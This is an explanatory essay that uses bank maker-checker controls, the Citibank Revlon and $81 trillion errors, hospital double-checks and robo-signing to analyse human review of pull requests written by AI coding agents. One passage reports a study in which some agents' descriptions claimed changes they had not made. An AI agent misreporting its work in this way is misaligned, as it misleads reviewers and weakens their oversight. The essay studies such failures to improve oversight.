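# Maker-checker controls in finance and human approval of AI coding agents' pull requests

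## Maker-checker and what it predicts for code approval

Maker-checker, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, requires one person, the maker, to prepare a transaction and a different person, the checker, to approve it before it takes effect. Banks apply it to payments and changes in customer records, and accounting departments apply it to invoices and journal entries. Well before AI, software teams had a similar rule that one programmer writes a change and another approves it before it joins the team's shared code. Many teams now give the maker's role to coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task and then write, test and submit code changes on their own, but a person still approves the result.

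How much protection that approval provides depends on conditions that bank regulators and accounting bodies have documented over decades. Their rules make it possible to predict where human approval of agent-written code is likely to work and where it is likely to become a formality.

### One payment, from entry to release

The rule is strictest for wire transfers, because a bank cannot take the money back after sending one. US banks send most large payments over the Fedwire Funds Service, which the Federal Reserve runs. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a set of procedures for Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examiners, describes Fedwire settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable. A single payment can range from $1 to just under $1 billion.

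The FFIEC's *FedLine* (2003) describes the steps in unusual detail. This booklet from the US bank regulators' joint council covers the PC software that banks then used to reach Fedwire. Banks have since moved to a newer program, but the logic is the same. Suppose a company asks its bank to send $250,000 to a supplier. The company's signed request is the source document. A clerk, the maker, keys the amount, the receiving bank's routing number and the supplier's account number into a message, with a reference number that ties the message to the request. The software can reject a reference number that is already in use, to prevent the bank from paying the same request twice.

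The message then waits until a second clerk, the checker, opens it and retypes certain fields. The FFIEC recommended re-keying at least the dollar amount, and suggested that banks consider adding the account and routing numbers. If the two entries agree, the software queues the payment and sends it to the Federal Reserve. Much of the protection comes from the re-keying, because it gives the software a second figure to compare with the first. A bank could also choose to have no fields re-keyed, in which case the checker only looked the message over before releasing it. The booklet calls this sight verification.

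Three settings controlled who could act as checker. The loosest let makers verify their own messages, which the booklet marks as very high risk. The middle setting barred only the last person to have touched the message, so the maker could still verify it if a colleague had since changed it. The strictest, which the regulators recommended, barred anyone who had entered or updated the payment. A bank could also set a dollar threshold below which no checker was needed; the recommended threshold was zero. These controls failed if a clerk held two user IDs, because the clerk could enter a payment under one and verify it under the other. More than twenty years later, FDIC examiners still check that nobody authorized to send wires has more than one set of credentials.

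The rule determines how many staff a bank needs. The Federal Reserve's FAQ page on the current program, *FedPayments Manager for the Fedwire Funds Service via The FedLine Advantage Solution*, gives the minimum as two transfer specialists and one supervisor. Only the supervisor can change the processing options, including verification. After a payment is sent, someone compares it with records that, according to the FDIC, should come from systems other than the one that produced it.

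### Four duties kept apart

Maker-checker is one application of separation of duties, the rule that no one person may carry a transaction through all its stages. Accountants usually separate four duties. Authorisation is deciding that a transaction may happen. Custody is control of the asset, which for a wire means the power to release the money. Recording is entering the transaction, and reconciliation is comparing the records with independent evidence afterwards. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, known as the Green Book, lists nearly the same duties but has reviewing in place of reconciliation.

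One of the rule's two purposes is to make fraud harder. COSO is a private body funded by five American accounting and auditing associations, and most large US companies use its internal control framework. It gives the example of a manager who authorises sales on credit. If the same manager also kept the accounts of what customers owe and handled the cash, the manager could invent a sale and nobody would notice. If those jobs were divided between two employees, they would have to collude to commit the fraud. The GAO notes that collusion does happen, so separation lowers the risk of fraud without removing it. *Payment Systems*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, warns that weak controls give insiders the chance to divert payments to themselves.

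The other purpose is to catch honest mistakes. An error must get past two people instead of one, and COSO claims only that this makes someone more likely to find it. For code approval, the more important question is how much more likely, which can be calculated.

Auditors also sort controls by when they operate. Preventive controls, such as the checker's verification of a wire, operate before an item takes effect, and detective controls, such as the later reconciliation, operate afterwards. The GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective, and to strengthen and speed up detective controls where prevention is not possible. Small organisations often cannot separate duties. COSO accepts this but asks for a substitute control. For example, if a salesperson can change the price list, someone outside sales should periodically review which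 prices the salesperson changed and why.

### One pull request, from task to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop, the requester, learns that some invoices are off by a cent and asks a coding agent to fix the error. The agent makes a working copy of the shared code, finds the function that rounds prices, and rewrites a few lines. It also writes tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with an expected value. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review before they are added to the shared code.

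A reviewer who opens the pull request finds the agent's summary, the test results, and the diff, which shows line by line what the change removes and adds. Most teams have the hosting service run the tests again on separate machines, usually together with older tests that other people wrote. A team can also require a recorded approval, called the merge approval, so that the service blocks the change until someone with the right permissions approves it. The reviewer can ask for corrections, leave comments, or approve without comment. An approval without comment may follow an hour of careful reading or no reading at all. Once approved, the change merges into the shared code, and at many companies it reaches customers soon afterwards with no further human step.

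The two processes line up as follows.

| Duty | Wire transfer | Agent-written pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The maker keys in the payment | The agent writes the change |
| Authorisation | The checker verifies it | The reviewer gives merge approval |
| Custody | Staff and systems able to release funds | People and systems able to merge and deploy |
| Reconciliation | Other staff compare payments with independent records | Monitoring, bug reports and later audits |

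Code approval broadly resembles maker-checker but differs in the details. Approving a merge is much more like sight verification than re-keying, because the reviewer looks at the maker's work and agrees with it without producing a second version that a machine could compare with the first. Code also has no source document like the signed payment request, which a checker could use to determine whether an entry is right.

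### Rules that already require a second person

Several audit and security rules already required code changes to involve a second person before AI agents began writing code. The GAO requires changes to federal agencies' systems to go through formal authorisation, documentation, testing and independent review. It also asks managers to consider dividing the design, testing and installation of new systems among different people, so that no one person controls every critical stage.

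The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 indirectly pushes companies with shares on the US market to have a second person approve code changes. Section 404 aims to strengthen the internal controls behind a company's published financial information, according to the OTS, a former US regulator of savings institutions. The section does not mention code, but auditors test the controls over changes to the software that calculates the published figures. They typically ask for evidence that someone other than the programmer approved each change before it went live. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more direct. Under its requirement 6, if a company relies on manual review of its own software, someone other than the author who knows secure coding must review each change, and management must approve it before release.

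Guidance on AI has begun to build on these rules. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, written for COSO, Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) say that organisations should treat generative AI output as claims that need validation, and that automation can multiply small errors into systemic ones. They leave the older controls over software changes in force, so a company in one of these regimes cannot drop the second person just because an agent wrote the code. An auditor can confirm from the log that a second person approved the change, but needs more evidence to judge whether that person would have caught a fault.

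### The arithmetic of dependent errors

Let *p* be the share of items in which the maker errs, and *m* the share of those errors that the checker misses. The share of all items that go out wrong is *p* × *m*. An escaped defect is a fault of this kind, one that was present when the checker approved the item and that the checker did not catch. Take a maker who errs in 2% of items and a checker who misses 10% of errors. Then 0.2% of items escape: out of 10,000, the maker gets 200 wrong and the checker lets 20 of those through. (These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody measured them.)

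It is easy to underestimate *m*, the conditional probability that the checker misses an error given that the maker has made it. It can be far higher than the checker's general competence would suggest. In the wire transfer example, if the supplier's account number is wrong on the request itself, the maker and the checker both type the same wrong number, the entries match, and the money goes to a stranger, even though both clerks did their jobs. If shared sources of this kind raise the miss rate to 70%, then 1.4% of items escape, or 140 in 10,000. That is seven times as many as before, with a checker who is no less skilled or diligent.

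It helps to see what a 70% miss rate could consist of. Say the checker never catches an error that comes from the shared source, and misses 10% of the others. The overall miss rate reaches 70% when two thirds of the maker's errors come from the shared source:

⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 10% = 70%

If a second checker of equal skill works from the same source, errors from that source still all get through. Each checker independently misses a tenth of the remaining third, so 1% of those escape both. The combined miss rate is 67%, and the share of items that go out wrong falls from 1.4% to 1.34%. If the two checkers had been independent of the maker and of each other, the second would have cut that share from 0.2% to 0.02%. On these numbers, a second checker adds almost nothing when everyone relies on the same material, while giving the one existing checker a separate source would bring the rate back down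 to 0.2%.

A rubber stamp is the extreme case, an approval that hardly depends on whether the item is sound. Its *m* is close to 100%, so nearly all of the 2% goes out.

### Five conditions and five predictions

The control frameworks describe most of what keeps *m* low, but the descriptions are scattered. The arrangement into the five conditions below is this reference's own, as are the predictions drawn from them.

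The checker has to be a different person from the maker, which is why the wire desk bans second user IDs. A developer who gives a task to an agent and then approves the agent's pull request is in much the same position as a clerk with two IDs, because the log shows two identities but one human is behind both. Maker-checker therefore predicts that approval by the requester adds no second person. The requester did not write the code and may well catch the agent's slips by reading it. But this review does little about a mistake in the request, because a requester who misunderstood the problem will judge the change by the same misunderstanding, and it does nothing to stop a dishonest requester. Emett and colleagues illustrate people working together with AI by describing a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it. They do not call this separation of duties, and a company that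 copied the arrangement would still need a second person to have maker-checker.

The checker also needs evidence that the maker did not produce. COSO separates approval, in which a supervisor may simply judge that an expense report looks reasonable, from verification, which compares two items and follows up if they disagree. The less independent the two items are, the less verification can catch. An agent writes both the summary and the passing tests that come with its pull request. If the shop's invoices should be rounded once, on the total, but the agent takes the task to mean rounding every line, it will write code that rounds every line, tests that expect this, and a summary that agrees with both and reports the rounding fault as fixed. Maker-checker therefore predicts that a reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary and tests will approve the mistakes in them. Tests that other people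 wrote earlier are better evidence, and so is a real invoice worked out by hand. Emett and colleagues suggest cross-checking outputs across independent AI models, which could help, though the arithmetic above applies to models as well, so the gain depends on how rarely they make the same mistake.

Reviewers have limited time and attention. The OCC's *Internal Control* observes that even well-trained and well-meaning staff can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". The term "review" also covers checks of very different depth. In COSO's example, a supervisor reviewing a reconciliation may check only that the spreadsheet has been filled in, or may follow up each discrepancy. The most thorough review is to redo the work, but a team that redid everything its agents produced would gain nothing from using them. According to a summary by UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo centre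 for information assurance, COSO's guidance on AI reserves this level of review for high-risk uses and allows sampling where less is at stake.

If code approval works like maker-checker, reviewers will scrutinize each change less as volume rises and as good changes accumulate. Higher volume leaves less time for each review. If a team merges 100 changes a week, 2% are faulty, and reviewers miss 10% of the faults, one fault gets through every five weeks. If agents raise the count to 300 and the hurried reviewers miss 30%, 1.8 faults get through each week, nine times as many from three times as many changes. Bank examiners treat volume as a risk in itself, and the FDIC has them ask how a bank's risk assessment accounts for a substantial increase in wire transfers.

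As good changes accumulate, the reviewer comes to expect them. At an error rate of 2%, one change in fifty is faulty. If a better agent lowers the rate to 0.5%, only one in two hundred is, and the reviewer learns that careful checking seldom finds a fault. That lesson is reasonable to some extent. But if the reviewer's miss rate then rises from 10% to 40%, 0.2% of all changes are still defective and approved, the same share as with the worse agent. The reviewer will also have trouble noticing the rise, because a run of sound changes and a run of missed faults look the same at the moment of approval.

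The fourth condition is that the checker has real power to refuse, both formally and in practice. Formally, nobody should be able to release an item past the checker. The old FedLine software had a supervisor's override that allowed this, and the FFIEC wanted banks to activate it for funds transfers only in unusual situations and to switch it off afterwards. In practice, the power to refuse depends on what happens to the checker who uses it. The same booklet cautions that a setting that holds every payment until a supervisor releases it may create a backlog and prove unworkable on a busy desk. Each refusal also holds up work, on a smaller scale. This counts against a checker whose manager tracks completed items, while the harm from a wrong approval usually comes later and falls on someone else. The prediction is therefore that where output is the target, checkers will treat approval as a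 step to get through and will rarely refuse, whatever the quality of the work. Emett and colleagues seem to have the same danger in mind when they say that performance objectives for AI should cover accuracy and safety, among other things, as well as adoption rates.

Finally, a later control has to catch what the checker missed. For payments, this is reconciliation. Even when a wire cannot be reversed, the bank learns of the loss through reconciliation and can pursue the recipient and repair the procedure. According to the GAO, the value of a detective control depends on how promptly the correction follows. Code has an advantage here because a team can usually undo a merged change in minutes, although this does not restore deleted records or recall leaked ones. But the team has to discover the fault first. A change that crashes the checkout page triggers alarms within the hour, while one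 that rounds tax slightly wrong or lets a former employee keep access to customer files may go unnoticed for years. Maker-checker predicts that misses will surface only where something after review can detect them. A low count of escaped defects may therefore mean that reviewers are catching the faults or that nobody has yet found the ones they missed.

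## Citibank's Revlon payment: three approvals of one mistake

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It also sent them about $894 million of principal, although three people had approved the transaction. Banks rarely publish the details of such mistakes, but this one led to a trial, and Judge Jesse Furman set out the events of that afternoon almost minute by minute. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, repeated his findings nearly word for word in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). All three approvers knew that the principal had to stay in the bank, and the same mistake led each of them to believe that it would.

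### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion from many lenders in 2016 and did not have to repay it until September 2023. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of the lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were exchanging their share of the old loan for a share of a new one. In such an exchange the borrower pays the interest accrued so far and hands over notes in the new loan instead of repaying principal. Revlon decided, for administrative convenience, to pay the accrued interest to all the other lenders too.

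Citibank's staff processed the loan in a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to carry out the exchange there was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay all the lenders' interest, and the staff would direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account for entries in which no cash moves. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan without the departing lenders. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so any principal that left the bank would be Citibank's own money.

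### Three fields and one warning

Most payments Citibank handled in Flexcube went to third parties, so the program wired money out unless the user overrode it. To keep the principal in the bank, the user had to tick boxes on a menu and enter the wash account's number in the field beside each. Citibank's manual required staff to set all three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account.

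The bank used what it called a six-eye procedure, in which a maker entered the transaction, a checker verified it and an approver reviewed the work of both. The maker worked for Wipro, an outsourcing company based in India, but handled only Citibank business. Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. he entered the transaction, setting PRINCIPAL to the wash account and leaving FRONT and FUND unchanged.

The result looked right. Lowenstein's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary on the trial judgment, describes the screenshot in the court record, in which the user has clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal ledger account. Someone who had not read the manual closely would have no reason to guess from the names of the other two fields that they also controlled where the principal went.

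At 5:45 the maker emailed the checker, a Wipro team manager, that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the transaction, reached the same conclusion and wrote "Principal set to Wash" to the approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

The last safeguard was an on-screen warning that appeared as the checker took the final steps to release the payment: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank". When prompted to continue, he clicked yes. The warning did not show the amount or whether the money was interest, principal or both. Because some money was supposed to leave the bank, the same warning would have been accurate for a correct entry.

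Showing an amount might not have been enough either. At 6:53 the maker sent the checker the supporting documents, including screenshots that listed both $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger figure was the transfer to the wash account. The screen could have contradicted this belief only by showing how much money was leaving the bank.

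The court's findings make clear that the extra approvals added little protection because the checker and the approver shared the maker's belief that PRINCIPAL alone was sufficient. Both reviewers could be expected to miss every error that followed from it, as could a fourth colleague with the same understanding of Flexcube. The findings do not explain how three people in two organisations came to hold that belief.

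Even re-keying, which bank regulators recommended for wires, would probably have failed here if it had meant setting up the same screen again, because the checker would have ticked the same single box and the two entries would have matched. The staff needed to compare the money going out with a figure from another source. Citibank had two such figures. One was the sum that Revlon had sent that afternoon. The other was in the notices that the same team sent to the lenders at about 5:30, which listed the interest each lender would receive and mentioned no principal.

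### The checker finds the error himself

At about nine the next morning, the checker opened the program he used to look for "cash breaks", which are discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits. He quickly saw that the principal had gone to the lenders. He was one of the three people who had approved the error, and he understood Flexcube no better than he had the evening before. He caught the error this time because he was looking at where the money was instead of at the settings.

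After the discovery, he still believed the settings were correct. At 9:37 he wrote to the approver that the principal had been set to wash but seemed to have gone out anyway, and asked whether to raise this with the technology staff. The approver suspected a technical fault and told his own team that Flexcube was "not working properly". At 10:46 the maker also sent technical support screenshots of the options he had selected. The approver did not learn until later that day that the software had done what its settings required. More discussion among the three would probably not have revealed this, since each would have confirmed what the others thought.

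Early that morning, an administrator for funds managed by HPS, one of the lenders' representatives, had emailed HPS in surprise that the whole principal had arrived when Citibank's notice did not mention it. The administrator had much less information than the bank's staff, but could notice the discrepancy by comparing the payment with the notice, without knowing anything about Flexcube.

### Two years to get the money back

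Citibank began asking for its money back at about 2:25 p.m. on 12 August. Managers for about two hundred lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, who represented 126 lenders and about $500 million, refused. They had a strong reason to keep the money, since investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

In February 2021 Judge Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. He relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, under which a creditor may keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not cause the mistake and had no notice of it. On 8 September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that judgment, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and that the rule did not protect them anyway because the loan was not yet due.

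By mid-December 2022, Citibank had recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022), and all ten holdouts had agreed to settle. Judge Furman then dismissed the case. The creditors' remaining share was $504 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory*. Citibank had found the error within about fifteen hours, during its morning reconciliation, but needed two years and a successful appeal to correct it.

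### $81 trillion in place of $280

In April 2024 an employee of the same banking group credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times published as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). In mid-March a sanctions filter had stopped four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so Citi's technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

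A second official, assigned to check the entry before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and traced it to the payment. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The two checkers seem to have failed in different ways. The Revlon checker lacked knowledge of the software that he needed. Spotting an extra $81 trillion takes no special knowledge, so the official in 2024 may not have looked at the amount, or may have been used to ignoring the zeros on that screen. It is unclear from the newspaper's account which happened. Re-keying would very likely have helped in the 2024 case, because a second person typing $280 from the original payment would have entered a figure that did not match.

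In both cases the preventive control failed and a detective control found the error. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) quotes a Citi spokesperson, who told Fortune that the bank's detective controls found the error and that its "preventative controls" would have stopped any funds from leaving. The official's check was a preventive control and had already failed, so the spokesperson must have meant later controls that stop money from leaving the bank. The claim is believable for $81 trillion, which is far more than any bank has, but the entry never reached those controls, so we have only Citi's word for it. A limit on payment size would have helped less in the Revlon case, where the money was divided among 315 lenders.

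The detective controls had an advantage that did not depend on more careful staff, because account balances and cash breaks record a transaction's effect, while the checkers had reviewed its preparation. However, these controls can find an error only after it has taken effect. Citi could reverse the $81 trillion entry because both accounts were on its own ledgers, but the Revlon money was already held by others.

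Neither case shows that heavy workloads cause checkers to fail. In the Revlon case, three people handled one unusual transaction over roughly an hour, and the court traced the error to their mistaken belief about the fields. People familiar with the 2024 entry blamed an input error and a cumbersome backup screen. The staff may have been busy both times, but neither account establishes that.

Two famous failures are also weak evidence of how often second checks succeed. The Irish Times reports that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, in which the bank processed a wrong amount but recovered the money. The count leaves out every error that a checker stopped, and there is no good figure for the industry because banks do not have to report near misses. To measure what a second check adds, someone would have to count errors with and without it.

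### Nurses who check each other's doses

Researchers have made that count in hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In 2016, Westbrook and colleagues had trained observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find the errors.

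The study distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse went through every step the observer could see, such as comparing the medicine with the chart and the amount in the syringe with the order, without the first nurse saying what the answer should be. A check was primed if the first nurse gave away details at even one step, for example by naming the drug the second nurse was about to confirm. Hospital policy required independent checks and included a flow chart of the procedure. The observers recorded the following results for the 3,563 doses that required a double-check.

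| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Error rates were similar with and without a double-check, at 72 and 71 errors per 100 doses respectively, though an audit that checked only whether a second nurse had taken part would have found the policy working well. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences among nurses, doses and wards, a double-check was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The comparison group was also small, and if nurses tended to skip the check on simple doses, that would have hidden some of the benefit.

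Double-checks were associated with fewer errors when the hospital left them optional. Nurses asked for one on 416 of the 1,577 doses where they had the choice, and the error rate was 29 per 100 with the check and 37 without. Only seven of these checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses use their judgement about when a second look is worthwhile. A nurse who is unsure about a calculation may also give the colleague something specific to examine, unlike a nurse who is following a rule for every dose. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

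*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review that includes the Sydney results, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and finish a separate check before looking at the first nurse's verification. Too few nurses did this in the Sydney study to establish how well it works. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, provides some evidence from 82 nurses in simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when one person checked and 77.7% when two checked independently.

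That is a real gain, but smaller than independent checks would produce. If one nurse misses 33.7% of errors and a second nurse's misses are independent of the first's, the pair should miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, and catch 89%. The pairs achieved roughly half of that improvement. Some errors are harder for everybody to see, which would account for part of the gap. The researchers also found social loafing, where people try less hard when someone else shares the task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and for them the second check brought no significant gain. Among more experienced nurses, a second check raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%.

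### Several reviewers and one description

If two or three reviewers read a coding agent's description of its change before they read the code, their checks are primed, as the nurses' were. In the online shop example, the agent should have rounded only the invoice total, but it might write in its description that the new code rounds each line. Two reviewers could each read this, confirm that the code rounds each line, and approve a change that makes the invoices wrong.

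The description in this example is more dangerous because it is accurate. The note "Principal set to Wash" also accurately described the field that the maker had set, but it was wrong about what the software would do as a result. A reviewer who compares a description with the code will catch an agent that has misreported its work, but can easily miss a misunderstanding that appears in both.

Reviewers seem less likely to accept a pull request when its description and code disagree. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found serious mismatches in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The most common problem was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests (about 115), compared with 80.0% of the others. An agent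 that misreports its work may also have written worse code, so the mismatch may not explain the lower acceptance rate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits. These findings suggest that misreporting is uncommon, but they don't measure how often the description and the code contain the same mistake.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers rely on what the agent gives them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with more clearly structured descriptions, although the researchers point out that those changes may have been easier or better. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises results from Duma and colleagues, who found that people who took part in reviews of AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.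 Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent towards a solution is likely to share its view of the problem.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which repeated AI review failed to catch a mistake. One test program used the wrong method to interpolate between known rates. The code was well written, and neither it nor its documentation stated which method was right. In all five review runs, the AI reviewers raised the same irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the program correct. Like Citibank's three approvers, they lacked the information that would have exposed the fault. The experiment is only an illustration, since it used a handful of test programs and no human reviewers.

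Extra approvers of a pull request should therefore help with faults that a reader can see in the code itself, such as a missing check for an empty order, though by less than their number suggests if each leaves some of the work to the others. They should help little with a misunderstanding that they all pick up from the agent's description. It would be more useful for one reviewer to work out the correct total for a real invoice before reading the pull request, and then run the new code on that invoice. This is like comparing Citibank's outgoing wires with the $7.8 million that Revlon had sent.

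None of these pull request studies tests the prediction directly. To do that, researchers would have to plant misunderstandings in agents' changes and show the agent's description to only some of the reviewers. If the Citibank pattern holds for code, two reviewers who start from the original request should catch more of the planted misunderstandings than two who start from the description, and adding a third who also starts from the description should make little difference.

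## Foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials signed in bulk

Citibank's approvers looked at the Revlon payment but misunderstood it, while in other cases people have kept approving things without looking at them. Around 2010, employees of US mortgage companies swore in court papers to facts they had not verified, a practice that became known as robo-signing. In 2023, doctors who had worked for the health insurer Cigna described signing batches of fifty payment denials that software had selected. The Cigna case is closer to the approval of agent-written code because humans were approving a machine's work.

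### What a foreclosure affidavit was for

A mortgage servicer collects the payments on a home loan and forecloses if the borrower stops paying. In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, it had to foreclose through a court. HUD, the US housing department, insures many home loans and pays out when one ends in foreclosure. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes the court procedure. In many cases, an employee of the servicer signed an affidavit, a sworn statement that the servicer owned or held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases on the documents, without a trial, so the affidavit took the place of a witness's testimony.

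Whoever prepared the affidavit, often an outside law firm, was the maker. The employee who signed it was the checker and was supposed to compare its facts, including the amount owed, with the servicer's records. A notary then had to watch the employee sign, to confirm that a real person had sworn to the amounts, but did not check the amounts themselves.

### Up to 600 documents a day

HUD's inspectors interviewed 22 signers and 11 notaries at Wells Fargo. Some signers admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, which leaves 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. Most checked only that their own name was correct on the page, and many did not read the affidavits. The few who said they verified the figures signed very few affidavits. The notaries notarised up to 1,000 documents a day, routinely without seeing anyone sign. Some stamped documents before anyone had signed them,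 and some lent their stamps to others.

HUD reviewed four other large servicers at the same time. At Ally Financial, one employee routinely signed 400 affidavits a day and 10,000 a month without reviewing the supporting documents, according to The Wall Street Journal (2012). Ally said it regretted possible procedural deficiencies and that senior managers had acted quickly once they knew. Swanson, in *OIG Audit*, reports that a Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years, or about 136 per working day. That left about three and a half minutes for each, which might be long enough to compare a figure or two with a record. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the manager signed without checking, and the admissions at Wells Fargo are stronger evidence of the practice.

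Wells Fargo at first let the inspectors interview only five of the 14 signers and notaries it had named, because the other nine had told the bank's own lawyers about questionable practices. It later agreed to those nine interviews on condition that its managers and attorneys attended, and it chose and paid the employees' lawyers. Under those conditions, employees had little reason to exaggerate their admissions. However, HUD did not show Wells Fargo a draft of the findings, so they do not include the bank's side.

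Many of the signers could not have done a proper check even with more time. Wells Fargo gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign, and they had no other duties or authority. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. Most told the inspectors that they had no relevant education or experience, and the bank did not train them until October 2010, when HUD's review began.

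### A manager who had her staff read the affidavits

Wells Fargo's signers told upper management that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers would now receive their documents, often more than 100, at 9 a.m. and have to sign them by noon. The email announcing the change encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing, which allows 18 seconds per document for 100 documents. Notaries were to receive the documents by 12:30 p.m. and finish by 2 p.m.

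One mid-level manager then tried to find out how many people the work needed. She planned a two-week study in which she and her staff would read and verify each affidavit before signing it. Within days the backlog was so large that upper management noticed, called the study unauthorised and told her to return to signing without reading. The manager herself described the episode to HUD's inspectors. It comes close to an experiment, because the signers started checking while the staff and the documents stayed the same.

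The problem went well beyond one bank. In late 2010 the Federal Reserve and three other bank regulators examined 14 servicers, which handled more than two thirds of the market, and read about 2,800 foreclosure files. Most of the servicers had too few staff or had recently hired inexperienced people. The examiners also criticised an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines". Volume had risen sharply since 2007, and the largest servicers were starting more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. At most of the 14, the examiners could not clearly trace the figures in an affidavit to the servicer's own records.

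The servicers' auditors should have noticed the weaknesses, but in July 2011 the Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that internal audits and self-assessments had missed them. HUD and the bank regulators began their reviews only after public allegations in the autumn of 2010, more than two years after Wells Fargo's email.

### Mostly right, and still unchecked

Nearly all the borrowers in the regulators' sample were far behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. The GAO summarised the regulators' findings as pervasive problems with documents but no widespread unjustified foreclosures. Some affidavits misstated the amount, typically by less than $500, and almost half of these errors disadvantaged the borrower.

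Most people facing foreclosure had stopped paying, so even a signer who read nothing would usually swear to something true. The examiners' findings therefore mainly reflect how often the maker was right, and do not show that the missing checks did little harm. The check mattered for the exceptions, and the examiners found a small number: borrowers who were legally protected because of their military service, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had qualified for reduced payments on trial. A signer with the full file and enough time could have caught these cases. The regulators said their sample was too small to estimate how many such foreclosures there were, and they had not gone through the full payment histories.

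The regulators nevertheless took formal enforcement action against all 14 servicers in April 2011 and ordered each to hire an independent firm to look for borrowers the servicer had harmed. In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with the five servicers HUD had reviewed.

Wells Fargo had by then trained its signers to verify the figures and restored the time they needed to do it. The HUD Office of Inspector General was still not satisfied, partly because the signers might be checking against a screen that showed compiled figures instead of against the bank's books. Such a check would not be independent, and even a careful signer would confirm any error in the compilation.

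### Software that selects claims and doctors who sign

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one medically necessary. When a doctor's office bills Cigna, the software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the claim with the list. If they match, it can approve payment automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer may refuse payment on medical grounds.

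In March 2023, Patrick Rucker and colleagues at ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's system for denying insurance claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials.

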